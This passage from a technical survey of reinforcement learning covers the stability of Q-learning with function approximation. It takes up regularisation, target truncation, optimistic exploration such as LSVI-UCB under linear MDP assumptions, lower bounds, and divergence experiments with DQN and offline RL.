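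Regularisation can improve the solution as well as the stability. In Scherrer's version with γ = 0.83, the regularised solution is θ = 0.5/(0.01 + η). This is 50 without regularisation, 4.5 for η = 0.1 and 0.5 for η = 1, while the best fit is 0.2. But a small η may only move the problem to other parameter values. At γ = 0.9 the solution becomes 0.5/(η − 0.2), which has no finite value at η = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, in another two-state example, η = 0.01 left a sharp peak in the error at certain sampling rates and η = 0.02 removed it.

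Regularisation can make the agent plan less far ahead. Chen and colleagues show that when values are stored in a table and the agent visits n state-action pairs equally often, regularisation has the same effect as dividing both the rewards and the discount factor by 1 + ηn. Reducing the discount factor can change the best policy, although scaling down the rewards does not. With 100 pairs and η = 0.001, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.9, so the agent plans about 10 steps ahead instead of 100. For evaluating a policy in the same table, Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires far more regularisation, with η above about 0.245, which reduces the effective discount factor to less than 0.04.

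They express this condition as a limit on the size of the features and say that rescaling can easily satisfy it. But halving all the features has the same effect on the values as quadrupling η, so rescaling does not avoid the bias. The condition is only sufficient. On Baird's star, their algorithm converged even with η = 0, while ordinary Q-learning with mild regularisation diverged.

Regularisation makes the target network unnecessary for a fixed policy, because it replaces A by A + ηI, which is positive definite for large enough η. Zhang and colleagues found it unclear whether the same approach works for Q-learning, but it does when the behaviour policy is fixed. Lee and Lim's description of Q-learning as a switch between policy evaluations also covers regularised Q-learning, in which each matrix A_π becomes A_π + ηI. Suppose xᵀA_πx is at least −c‖x‖² for every policy π. If η exceeds c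 and the steps are small, every possible update shortens the distance to the solution, whatever the order of the policies. The same inequality guarantees that exactly one solution exists.

That solution may depend heavily on η. In the single-state example with features 1 and 2 and a reward of 1, the unregularised equation has no solution for random data, but the regularised equation has one for any η above 0.2. Both actions have a true value of 10, while their estimated values are 15 and 30 for η = 0.3, 5 and 10 for η = 0.5, and 1.9 and 3.8 for η = 1.

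### Clipping the target

Chen and colleagues keep the discount factor and limit the targets instead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so their algorithm truncates every next-state estimate from the target network to the range from −1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ). The agent trains θ for K steps, copies it into θ̂ and starts the next regression from zero. Because the targets stay within a fixed range, the fitted values stay bounded too.

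The algorithm learns from one trajectory under a fixed behaviour policy that explores everything. After T copies, the expected largest error of the truncated estimates is at most

γ^T × (initial error) + (error from noisy, unfinished regressions) + e/(1 − γ).

Longer regressions with smaller steps shrink the middle term. In the last term, e is the largest error that fitting and truncating can introduce into the backup of any truncated estimate. With a table, e is zero, so the algorithm can approximate Q∗ as closely as desired, which the regularised methods cannot do.

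With shared parameters, e can be large. In the two-state example the limit is 10. From a positive start, θ grows by 8% per copy until the value of state 2 reaches the limit. Both targets are then 9, and the fit settles at θ = 5.4. The truncated values are 5.4 and 10 although the true values are zero, so truncation has turned divergence into soft divergence. The algorithm starts at θ = 0, which is correct here, but a reward of only 0.01 in state 1 is enough to start the growth, and the estimates reach the limit after about 70 copies. This is consistent with the theorem because e is 3.6 here, which makes the last term 36, larger than any error the truncated estimates could have.

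Results can be better than the bound guarantees. In Chen and colleagues' two-state problem, truncated Q-learning stabilised and its greedy policy was optimal, even though the features could not represent Q∗.

The paper does not prove that the estimates converge. Any limit would have to satisfy a truncated version of the projected Bellman equation, which always has a solution, but the paper leaves open whether that solution is unique. In general it is not. If all the rewards in the paper's own problem are zero and γ = 0.9, both θ = 0 and θ ≈ 2.76 satisfy the equation. The proof also does not extend to neural networks, because each frozen regression is then non-convex and may stop at a poor fit.

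The table compares the methods for linear approximators. None of them is designed to remove overestimation bias, which double estimators reduce.

| Method | Setting covered | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual gradient | Evaluating a fixed policy | Descends the mean squared Bellman error | Two independent next states or a model; slow learning; a different solution from TD's |
| Gradient TD | Evaluating a fixed policy | Converges to TD's solution | A second set of weights and step size; very slow when A is nearly singular; the solution may be poor |
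| Greedy-GQ | Q-learning | Reaches a stationary point of the projected error | The point may be far from Q∗ |
| Emphatic TD | Evaluating a fixed policy | Converges with probability 1 | Possibly unbounded variance; needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities |
| Averagers | Evaluation and Q-learning | Contracts by γ in the maximum norm | Cannot extrapolate; may miss an exact fit |
| Regularisation alone | Evaluation, and Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy | One stable solution if η is large enough | Biased values that depend on η |
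| Target network with regularisation and projection | Evaluation, and Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy | Converges to a regularised solution | In effect a lower discount factor; strict limit on feature size |
| Target network with truncation | Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy | Bounded estimates and an explicit error bound | The bound may be too loose to be useful; no proof of convergence |

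## Theory of optimistic exploration in large state spaces

Many of the stable algorithms above assume a behaviour policy that already explores everything, but exploring with random actions may take far too long. If only one sequence of 20 left-or-right moves leads to a reward, an agent that moves at random finds it about once in a million episodes. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) explains why ε-greedy and softmax exploration can be highly inefficient with linear value functions too. Optimistic values, which the designer deliberately keeps above the true ones, send the agent towards what it has not tried. This works reliably when the values are stored in a table, but several steps of the argument for it fail when states share parameters.

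### Why optimism works in a table

*Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example of what goes wrong without optimism. A single state has two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. If both value estimates start at zero, a greedy agent picks one action at random, that action's estimate rises, and the agent never tries the other. If both start at 2, the agent soon tries both and settles on the better one.

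The general argument has two parts. Suppose that no estimate is below the true value Q∗. Averages and maxima preserve order, so a backup T satisfies

TQ ≥ TQ∗ = Q∗,

and the new estimates are not below Q∗ either. Moving an estimate only part of the way to its target also keeps it above Q∗. With deterministic rewards and transitions, estimates that start at the highest possible return therefore never fall below the truth.

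The other part shows that high estimates cost little. Let V(s) be the highest estimate in state s, and define the excess of a state-action pair as

g(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[ r + γV(s′) ].

For a greedy agent, V(s) equals the estimate of the action it takes. Applying the definition at each step of its path gives

V(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … ],

where g₀, g₁ and so on are the excesses at the pairs it visits. Since V(s₀) is at least the best achievable value, the right-hand side also limits what the agent loses by not knowing the best policy. If the loss is large, the agent must be visiting pairs with a large excess, and each such visit lowers an estimate. So it either earns roughly what it expects or learns that it was wrong.

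A table limits how often this can happen. With n state-action pairs, rewards between 0 and 1 and no randomness, the estimates can fall by at most n/(1 − γ) in total. An update with an excess of at least x lowers one of them by at least αx, so there can be at most n/[αx(1 − γ)] such updates. For 100 pairs, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and x = 0.01, the limit is 100,000 updates.

When outcomes are random, an unlucky one can push an estimate below the true value. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, prove that greedy Q-learning still converges to a nearly optimal policy if the initial values are high enough. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, start with an optimistic model of the environment in which every action in every state returns the maximum reward. The agent follows the best policy for this model and corrects the model from experience, which yields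 near-optimal average reward in polynomial time.

*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) adds an exploration bonus to Q-learning itself. Each episode has H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, and each step has its own table that starts at H. On the N-th visit to a pair, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[ r + V(s′) + b ], with α = (H + 1)/(H + N).

The bonus b is of order √(H³/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is enough to cover the likely error after N visits. The first step size is 1, which erases the initial value, so the bonus has to keep the estimate high from then on. The step sizes are larger than the usual 1/N because early targets rely on estimates for later steps that are still far too high. The extended analysis *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (2020) points out that these larger step sizes prevent the losses from growing exponentially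 with H.

Theorists measure these losses by regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best policy over all episodes. Here regret is at most of order √(H⁴nT) after T steps, again apart from logarithms, so the bound on the average loss per step falls in proportion to 1/√T. A more complicated bonus reduces H⁴ to H³.

### Where shared parameters break the argument

The equation for the agent's loss holds for any approximator. What shared parameters can break is the guarantee that the estimates stay above Q∗.

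Least-squares fitting does not preserve order. For example, if three states at positions 0, 1 and 2 all have a true value of zero, and we fit a straight line to the targets 0, 0 and 6, the fitted values are −1, 2 and 5. No target is below the true value, and the line can represent the true values exactly, but the high target at position 2 still makes the estimate at position 0 pessimistic.

Averagers avoid this because their weights are never negative. In *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization*, Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2018) divide a continuous state space into cells and store one value per cell and action. One part of their bonus shrinks with visits, and the other covers differences between states in the same cell, which more visits cannot remove. When the objective is long-run average reward and the state space is one-dimensional, with rewards and transitions that vary smoothly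 enough, regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

Learning about one action can also remove the optimism from another action's estimate. Suppose a single state has two actions with estimated values θ₁ and 2θ₁ + θ₂. Their true rewards are 6 and 9, and θ = (6, −3) represents both exactly. The agent starts with θ = (10, −10), so both estimates are 10, and tries the first action until that action's estimate reaches 6. These updates change only θ₁, so the estimate of the second action falls from 10 to 2. A greedy agent then keeps taking the first action and never tries the second, which has the higher reward.

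Rashid and colleagues therefore keep the optimism outside the parameters. They add C/(N + 1)^M to each estimate, where N is the number of visits to that state-action pair and C and M are constants, and use the sum both to choose actions and in the targets. In a table with C = H, M ≥ 1 and the usual bonus on rewards, this matches the regret bound of optimistically initialised Q-learning. They also show that regret can grow in proportion to T if either the optimism in action selection or the bonus on rewards is removed. With shared parameters, the added term can keep an untried action attractive however the approximator generalises, but the optimistic targets still affect θ.

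That last effect is potentially the most serious, because with shared parameters there may be no limit to how much an extra reward can raise a value. In a table, an extra reward of b at every step raises a value by at most b/(1 − γ).

### A small bonus that starts divergence

Wiering's example shows how this can happen. The calculation that follows is worked out here and is not in Wiering's paper. States A and B have the estimated values 0.5θ and θ, all rewards are zero, γ is 0.9 and the correct θ is zero. Now add a bonus b to the reward in every update in A, but not to the final update in B. With h updates in A per episode and small steps, a positive θ changes per episode by

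α[ 0.5h(b + 0.4θ) − θ ].

Random actions give h = 10 on average, so the change in θ is α(5b + θ). Starting from θ = 0, any positive bonus makes θ positive, and θ then keeps growing even if the designer removes the bonus. With α = 0.1 and a bonus of 1 for a single episode of average length, θ rises to 0.49. After fifty more episodes without a bonus, θ is about 51.

With a negative bonus, by contrast, θ settles at 4b if it starts from zero. Once θ is negative, A has the higher estimate, and the change per episode becomes α(5b − 1.25θ), which is zero at θ = 4b.

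If the agent acts greedily, it goes straight to B, so h = 1 and a positive bonus makes θ settle at 0.625b. When the designer removes the bonus, θ returns to zero. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how long the agent stays in A:

| Average updates in A per episode | Probability of a random action | θ for a positive bonus b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.625b |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.67b |
| 4 | 0.83 | 10b |
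| 4.9 | 0.88 | 123b |
| 5 or more | 0.89 or more | Grows without limit |

The bonus supplies the initial error and pushes it in the dangerous direction, but it does not change the point at which learning becomes unstable. In this example, optimism is safe when the agent visits B often enough to test it. Even then, the agent's estimates can be inaccurate. Staying in A forever would collect the bonus at every step and be worth 10b, but the greedy agent's estimate for A is only 0.31b.

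### Optimism with linear features: LSVI-UCB

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that optimism can work with linear features under a strong assumption. Its algorithm, LSVI-UCB, combines least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Episodes again have H steps, with undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1. Each step has its own list θ of d parameters.

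Before each episode, the algorithm recomputes all the estimates from all past data, starting with the last step and working backwards. For each step it does the following:

1. It adds up φφᵀ over the state-action pairs visited at that step in past episodes, and adds the identity matrix. Call the result Λ.
2. It fits θ by regularised least squares to the targets r + V(s′), where V is the estimate it has just computed for the next step.
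3. It sets Q(s, a) to φ·θ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), or to H if that is smaller.

The agent then acts greedily on these estimates for one episode.

The square root in the bonus is larger when the agent has less data in the direction φ. If m = 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the bonus is β/√m, and m acts as the number of samples in that direction. For example, suppose the agent has visited pairs with features (1, 0) 99 times and nothing else. The bonus is 0.1β for those features, β for (0, 1) and about 0.61β for (0.8, 0.6). An untried action gets a smaller bonus if it resembles actions the agent has tried.

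The proof follows the tabular argument. Under the assumption, and with high probability, each regression estimates E[ r + V(s′) ] with an error no larger than the bonus, so adding the bonus makes the estimate at least as high as this backup. If V is optimistic at the next step, Q is therefore optimistic at the current one, and by induction backward from the last step, the estimates are optimistic throughout the episode. Capping the estimates at H preserves optimism because no true value exceeds H.

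The excess of any pair is then at most twice its bonus. Visiting a direction makes Λ grow there, which limits how large the bonuses can remain. At each of the H steps, the sum of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ over K episodes is at most of order d, apart from logarithms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses along the agent's path add up to at most about βH√(dK). Since β is proportional to dH, the regret is of order

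d^(3/2) H² √K = √(d³H³T),

with T = KH steps in all. It does not depend on the number of states or actions.

The targets contain estimates that come from the same data, so their errors need not average out as they would for a fixed function. Jin and colleagues therefore bound the error for every value function the algorithm could produce. The bonus enlarges this set of functions because it contains the d × d matrix Λ, so β has to grow with d instead of √d.

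The bound is informative only after many episodes. The average loss per episode falls below ε after about d³H⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. (The paper has H³ instead of H⁴, which does not follow from its regret bound.) With 10 features, 10 steps and ε = 1, a tenth of the highest possible return, this is 10 million episodes.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) uses weighted regression and a sharper bonus to reduce the regret to the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors. The results in its first version did not hold because of an error in the construction of an over-optimistic value function. The corrected version uses an over-optimistic value function that rarely changes.

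Let Δ be the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best one. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives a lower bound for a class of algorithms that keep using bonuses of this type. For each algorithm in the class and enough episodes, there is a problem satisfying the assumption below on which the expected regret is at least of order d²H³/Δ. A recent variant, LSVI-UCB++, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound is proved only for this class, so other ways of exploring might do better.

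### Every backup must be representable

Jin and colleagues assume a linear Markov decision process. Rewards are linear in the features, and so are the transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′),

where μ(s′) is an unknown list of d numbers for each next state. For any function V, the expected next value is then

E[ V(s′) ] = φ(s, a)·Σ μ(s′)V(s′),

which is linear in φ(s, a). The features can therefore represent the backup of every value function exactly, even one with a cap and a nonlinear bonus.

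Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, with features 1 and 2, fails this test because a backup gives both states the same value, which these features can't represent unless it is zero. Without discounting, each full fit multiplies the error by 1.2, or by about 9,100 over 50 steps. LSVI-UCB bootstraps, shares parameters and reuses data from old policies, so it has all three ingredients of the deadly triad. Under the assumption, however, the regression estimates the correct backup whatever the sampling distribution, and the bonus accounts for uncertainty in directions with little data. Full fits also matter because incremental updates can diverge even when every backup is representable, as in Baird's star.

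The assumption is restrictive. If transitions are deterministic and lead to n different states, the matrix of transition probabilities has rank n, so there must be at least n features. A game such as chess would need at least as many features as reachable positions.

The proof needs a weaker assumption than linear transition probabilities, because backups must be linear only for the value functions that the algorithm can produce. But Jin and colleagues also show that if every state has two actions with different features, and backups of linear functions are linear for every fixed policy, then the transition probabilities must be linear too. For two policies that choose actions with different features in a single state x and agree everywhere else, we can choose a linear function whose values for those two actions in x differ by 1. Its backups under the two policies then differ by exactly P(x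 | s, a), so this probability must be linear in the features.

When the backup uses the maximum instead of a fixed policy, the condition is weaker and is called linear Bellman completeness. It requires the backup of every linear action-value function to be linear. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) explains why standard bonuses fail under this condition. The condition does not cover nonlinear functions, so adding the bonus may produce an estimate whose backup the features cannot represent.

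Adding features can also destroy completeness, as Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) emphasise in *Frozen Policy Iteration*. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to itself, with no rewards. A single constant feature satisfies completeness. Adding a second feature that is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere breaks it, because the backup of that feature is nonzero only in state 1, and the two features cannot represent such a function. A larger approximator is therefore not always safer. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that guarantees for value-based methods typically need completeness as well as the ability to represent the true values.

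### When the assumption is only approximately true

Jin and colleagues also allow the reward and the transition probabilities to deviate from linearity by up to ζ for every state-action pair. With a bonus that grows over time to cover this error, the regret increases by a term of order ζdHT, ignoring logarithmic factors. This term is linear in T because more data cannot remove the error.

The added loss per episode is ζdH². With d = 10 features and H = 10 steps, ζ = 0.001 allows a loss of about 1 out of 10, and ζ = 0.01 makes the guarantee empty. With d = 100 and H = 100, the guarantee is empty even at ζ = 0.0001. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the actual loss may be smaller.

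A single badly represented state-action pair can determine ζ, even if good policies never visit it. Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021), in *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid this by not bootstrapping. Their algorithm, COPOE, adds an exploration bonus, evaluates policies from Monte Carlo returns and changes them gradually. Its guarantee depends on an average error over the states that a good comparison policy visits.

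This tolerance requires much more data. For a linear decision process, COPOE needs on the order of d³/[(1 − γ)¹³ε³] samples to come within ε of the best policy. At γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹³ alone is 10 trillion. The number of samples grows as 1/ε¹¹ for an earlier algorithm with the same tolerance, and as about 1/ε² for the best value-based methods.

### Representable optimal values are not enough

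*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that features that can represent Q∗ are not enough to find good actions efficiently, even though Q∗ is all the agent needs to act well. This holds even when the algorithm can query a simulator for any state and action. In the worst case, any algorithm that reliably finds good actions needs a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. With discounting, the number is exponential in d.

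The construction has one good action hidden among a great many. Each action has its own feature direction, and no two directions overlap much. The hidden action is best in every state, and taking it gives an immediate reward. Any other action gives no reward and moves the agent one level down a tree. At the bottom, the agent receives a reward of 1 with a tiny probability that depends slightly on the hidden action. The features are scaled from level to level so that Q∗ is exactly linear in them.

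A wrong first action lowers the expected return by at least 1/4. But the probability of a reward at the bottom is at most 1.5^(−H)/3, which is about one in two billion for H = 50. An algorithm must therefore either try a large share of the actions or wait for extremely rare rewards. Extrapolating from the bottom does not help, because least squares also magnifies the noise at each level. Weisz and colleagues prove that least-squares value iteration can still achieve a loss of at most δ with on the order of H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries.

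The result is less alarming for moderate problems because of its constants: the construction uses about e^((d−1)/128) actions, or roughly 2,450 for 1,000 features. But the difficulty does not depend on having so many actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) gives a lower bound for problems with few.

Random rewards are essential to the hardness result of Weisz and colleagues. In the hard construction, only the final rewards are random. Weisz and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier one by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy for problems with deterministic rewards and transitions, where an algorithm exists that chooses suboptimal actions at most d times, however many episodes it runs.

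Learning is easier if the features can represent the values of every policy, not just the best one. With a simulator, a polynomial number of queries is then enough to find a near-optimal policy. If the features represent these values with an error of up to ε, a polynomial number of queries is still enough to achieve a loss proportional to √d·ε, but achieving a loss proportional to ε can require exponentially many.

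These lower bounds on the amount of data needed apply to every algorithm, including those with better exploration or more stable updates. The NP-hardness result mentioned earlier concerns computing time instead.

### Random values in place of a bonus

Randomised least-squares value iteration, which the 2014 paper introduced, explores without a bonus. It perturbs the regression, for example by adding random noise to the training data, and acts greedily on the resulting values. The noise makes estimates vary most in directions with little data, so actions the agent knows little about sometimes look best. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes this as choosing a value function at random from those plausible given the data. The idea comes from Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is best.

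A randomly perturbed estimate is optimistic only some of the time. If the noise is normally distributed and the unperturbed estimate is at most one standard deviation of the noise below the true value, the perturbed estimate is above the true value with a probability of at least about 16%. Proofs have to show that optimistic episodes are frequent enough for the agent to learn.

*Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) proves a polynomial regret bound when values are stored in a table. For linear features, *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2019) combines the noise with optimistic initial values. It assumes low-rank transitions, much as Jin and colleagues do, and proves a regret bound of order d²H²√T. This is larger than LSVI-UCB's bound by a factor of √(dH), which is 10 with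 10 features and 10 steps per episode. Both are upper bounds, so they do not show which algorithm learns faster in practice.

The advantage of randomly perturbing θ over adding a bonus is that the values stay linear, so under linear Bellman completeness the features can still represent the backups of these values. But the noise does not give the features this property if they lack it, and it enters later targets through the maximum just as a bonus does.

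*Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) discusses a related tabular method that randomises Q-learning's learning rates. It notes that a gap remains between the proven efficiency of such methods and their practical performance.

### Exploring under weaker assumptions

Algorithms that learn from a polynomial number of samples under linear Bellman completeness have existed since at least 2020. They keep the set of all value functions that fit the data and act on an optimistic one. Mhammedi and colleagues explain that searching this set is computationally intractable even with linear features. For problems with deterministic transitions, they replace the search with systematic coverage of the features.

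Their algorithm works forwards through the episode. At each step it looks for a small set of policies whose average feature vectors can be combined, with coefficients of limited size, to approximate that of any other policy. Data from these policies are enough to estimate values in every relevant direction in feature space. Initial states and rewards may be random. The number of samples and the computing time are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, provided the agent can efficiently find the highest-valued action in a state. If there are few actions, it can compare them all.

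Ke and colleagues assume instead that the features can represent every policy's action values. This does not imply completeness. For example, two actions may have the same features because they lead to equally good states. If an estimate wrongly gives those states different values, its backup gives the two actions different values, which the features cannot represent. The assumption is more convenient than completeness because adding features never breaks it.

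The Frozen Policy Iteration algorithm avoids bootstrapped targets and keeps its data effectively on-policy. It treats a state-action pair as well explored when √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is small, where Λ comes from the stored data. Whenever the current state has an action that is not well explored, the agent takes one. After the episode, the algorithm stores only the return from the last step at which this happened onwards. Every action in the later states was already well explored, and the algorithm freezes its policy in such states. The stored return therefore remains a valid sample for later policies, even though the agent may never see the same state again.

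This works for deterministic transitions with random rewards and initial states. The regret over K episodes is of order √(d²H⁶K), up to logarithmic factors. When H = 1, the problem reduces to choosing a single action, and the dependence on d and K is the best possible. When transitions are random, the only algorithms known to be efficient in both data and computing time under this assumption need a simulator that can return to states the agent has already visited.

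## Experiments with neural networks

Most experiments on how often Q-learning diverges in practice start from DQN, which learned to play many Atari games with a maximum in its target, a target network and a replay buffer. The buffer stores past transitions, and DQN trains on random batches from it. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely without replay. But the stored transitions come from older policies, so replay also makes the data more off-policy. DQN therefore works on many games despite having all three ingredients of the deadly triad.

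### Impossible values in Atari games

To find out why, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* tests variants of DQN in every combination of four choices:

- **Target.** Plain Q-learning chooses and values the next action with the network in training. Target Q-learning and double Q-learning use the targets of DQN and Double DQN. "Inverse" double Q-learning swaps the two networks of Double DQN, so it reduces overestimation but still bootstraps from the network in training.
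- **Bootstrapping.** The target adds up 1, 3 or 10 observed rewards before it uses an estimate.
- **Network size.** There are four sizes, with 64 to 512 units in the last hidden layer.
- **Replay.** The agent samples stored transitions uniformly, or favours those with large temporal-difference errors. There are three strengths of this prioritisation, each with and without a partial correction by importance sampling.

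This makes 336 settings. The experimenters ran each one three times on 57 games, for about 20 million frames per run. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no return could exceed 100 in absolute value. They counted a run as showing soft divergence if any recorded action value exceeded 100 in absolute value.

| Runs | Share with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
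| Inverse double Q-learning, all settings | 33% |
| Double Q-learning, any network size | About 10% |
| Plain Q-learning, 1-step targets | 94% |
| Plain Q-learning, 10-step targets | 21% |
| Plain Q-learning, weakest to strongest prioritisation | 52% to 77% |
| Double Q-learning, weakest to strongest prioritisation | 2% to 23% |
| Plain Q-learning, small to larger networks | 53% to 67% |

Reducing overestimation alone roughly halves the rate of soft divergence, from 61% to 33%, and adding a separate target network lowers it much further, so both the maximum's bias and the moving target contribute. The effect of longer targets is harder to interpret, because they would reduce soft divergence even if no update were ever unstable. A bias of b per backup can accumulate to 100b with one-step targets, but only to b/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 10b, with ten-step targets.

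The threshold of 100 is also too high to catch every large overestimate, because attainable values in these games are usually far lower. A run with an estimate of 60 where the true value is 5 counts as stable.

No run produced an infinite or undefined value. In many runs the estimates shot above a million and then fell back below 100. The paper reproduces this pattern by adding a parameter u to the two-state example, which changes the values to θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u). With γ = 0.9, equal sampling and small steps, θ and u change at rates proportional to

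θ(0.4 + 0.3u − 0.2u²) and θ²(0.6 − 0.2u).

When u starts at 0, θ grows at first, which makes u rise faster. Once u passes about 2.35, the two values are similar enough for θ to shrink, and both go to zero. Here the growth of θ eventually causes θ to shrink, which cannot happen with a single parameter.

Runs with soft divergence tended to score worse, though some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well even with value estimates around 1,000, presumably because the errors didn't change how the actions ranked. The largest networks scored best despite showing soft divergence more often. The best setting used plain Q-learning, the least stable target overall, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. So a target that is usually unstable can work well when the other choices suit it, at least over 20 million frames.

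### Why values rarely overflow

*Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022) reports that a Q-network trained on a fixed dataset with plain gradient steps was unstable at every learning rate. Exponential growth of this kind seldom appears in ordinary DQN runs, partly because DQN normally uses Adam, which rescales each step to a roughly constant size, however large the gradient is. Larger errors then no longer cause larger steps, so the estimates can grow only polynomially, though learning can still fail.

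The Atari experiments used Adam with a step size of 0.0001 and made about 1.2 million updates per run, so a typical weight could move by at most about 120. The absence of overflow is therefore weak evidence that the underlying updates were stable. Wang and Ueda (2021) show in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* that DQN can diverge and stop working in realistic settings. Their convergent variant can use discount factors of about 0.9998, which correspond to a horizon of about 5,000 steps, and it learns several Atari games that DQN fails to learn.

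On small problems, experimenters can compare the estimates with the true values. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) did this on eight tasks, such as grid worlds and a discretised pendulum, and saw divergence in only 0.9% of their experiments. They mostly studied fitted Q-iteration, which trains a network on one fixed set of targets before computing the next. Larger networks came closer to the best solution they could represent, whereas in the Atari experiments larger networks were less stable.

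The two results are compatible. A large network can fit each set of targets almost exactly, so training it fully on each set works much like backing up values in a table. DQN takes a few small steps at a time, so the effect of each step on the values of other states matters, as it does on Baird's star.

Fu and colleagues also found that broader sampling distributions generally gave better performance, even when they differed greatly from the current policy's, so on-policy data were not always best. This does not contradict the on-policy theorem, which is about evaluating one policy, not improving it.

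### How an update at one pair moves the others

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, analyse those side effects directly. For two state-action pairs x and y, let

k(y, x) = ∇Q(y)·∇Q(x),

where ∇Q is the gradient of the estimate with respect to the network's parameters. This function is the neural tangent kernel. A small update at x with temporal-difference error δ changes the estimate at x by αδk(x, x) and the estimate at y by about αδk(y, x). If y is the pair whose value the target uses, the target moves by γαδk(y, x), and the error grows whenever

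γk(y, x) > k(x, x).

For linear features, k(y, x) is φ(y)·φ(x). In the two-state example, an update in state 1 has k(x, x) = 1 and k(y, x) = 2, so the error grows when γ is above 0.5, which matches the earlier calculation.

With many pairs, all these effects add up. Let qⱼ be the share of updates at pair j, and let E be the largest error in the estimates. The update at pair i itself removes at least α(1 − γ)k(i, i)qᵢE from an error of that size. Each temporal-difference error elsewhere is at most (1 + γ)E, so the other updates can add back at most α(1 + γ)E times the sum of |k(i, j)|qⱼ. For a fixed kernel, the average update is therefore a contraction in the maximum norm if, for every pair i,

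αk(i, i)qᵢ < 1 and (1 + γ) Σ |k(i, j)|qⱼ < (1 − γ)k(i, i)qᵢ,

with the sum over all j other than i. (The paper allows equality in the second condition, but this argument then shows only that the largest error does not grow.)

Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive. With γ = 0.99 and equal sampling, the combined influence of all other pairs on a given pair can be at most 0.5% of that pair's influence on itself. With 1,000 pairs, each of the others can have an average of only about five millionths of that influence, so the approximator must behave almost like a table. The condition is also far from necessary for stability. It fails in the two-state example for every γ, although learning with equal sampling is stable there for γ up to 5/6.

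PreQN is designed to cancel the side effects. For each batch, it solves a system of linear equations for an update that moves every estimate in the batch by the same fraction of its own error. It then shortens the step until the changes in the estimates point in nearly the same direction as the errors. On Baird's star, where the features are independent, an update over all seven states would act like an update to a table. In the two-state example, the errors at γ = 0.9 are 0.8θ and −0.2θ, but the single parameter can only move both values in the same direction. PreQN would reject every step, so learning would stall instead of diverging.

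Achiam and colleagues compared PreQN with TD3 and SAC on five simulated control tasks, with seven runs each. PreQN used one critic, no target network and plain gradient steps. It was competitive overall, doing better on Swimmer and Ant and worse on Hopper. Its hidden units were sine functions, chosen because their kernel has smaller side effects. With rectified linear units, PreQN occasionally diverged until the experimenters lowered the learning rate, which reduced its performance. PreQN cancels side effects within a batch, but not on pairs outside it, including those with next actions that the data do not contain.

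Smaller side effects did not always lead to higher scores either. Sine units made TD3's updates follow their targets more closely, but its scores were generally lower than with rectified units. The settings had been tuned for rectified units, so the comparison does not show how well TD3 would score with settings tuned for sine units.

### Runaway growth on fixed datasets

The problem is worse when an agent learns only from recorded data. If the network overrates an action that the dataset lacks, the agent never tries it and never sees the disappointing result. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, extend the kernel condition to a whole dataset. Let X be the recorded pairs and Y the next pairs that the targets use, with the highest-rated action in each next state. Divergence then depends on the matrix

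γk(Y, X) − k(X, X).

If the matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some pattern of errors raises its own targets faster than it raises the estimates. For a single transition, this condition reduces to the inequality above.

A network's kernel and its preferred actions normally change during training, which would make such a matrix hard to use, but in the diverging runs both stabilised. The preferred actions moved to the edge of the allowed range and stayed there, so the maximisation kept selecting the same poorly tested policy, as in Wiering's example.

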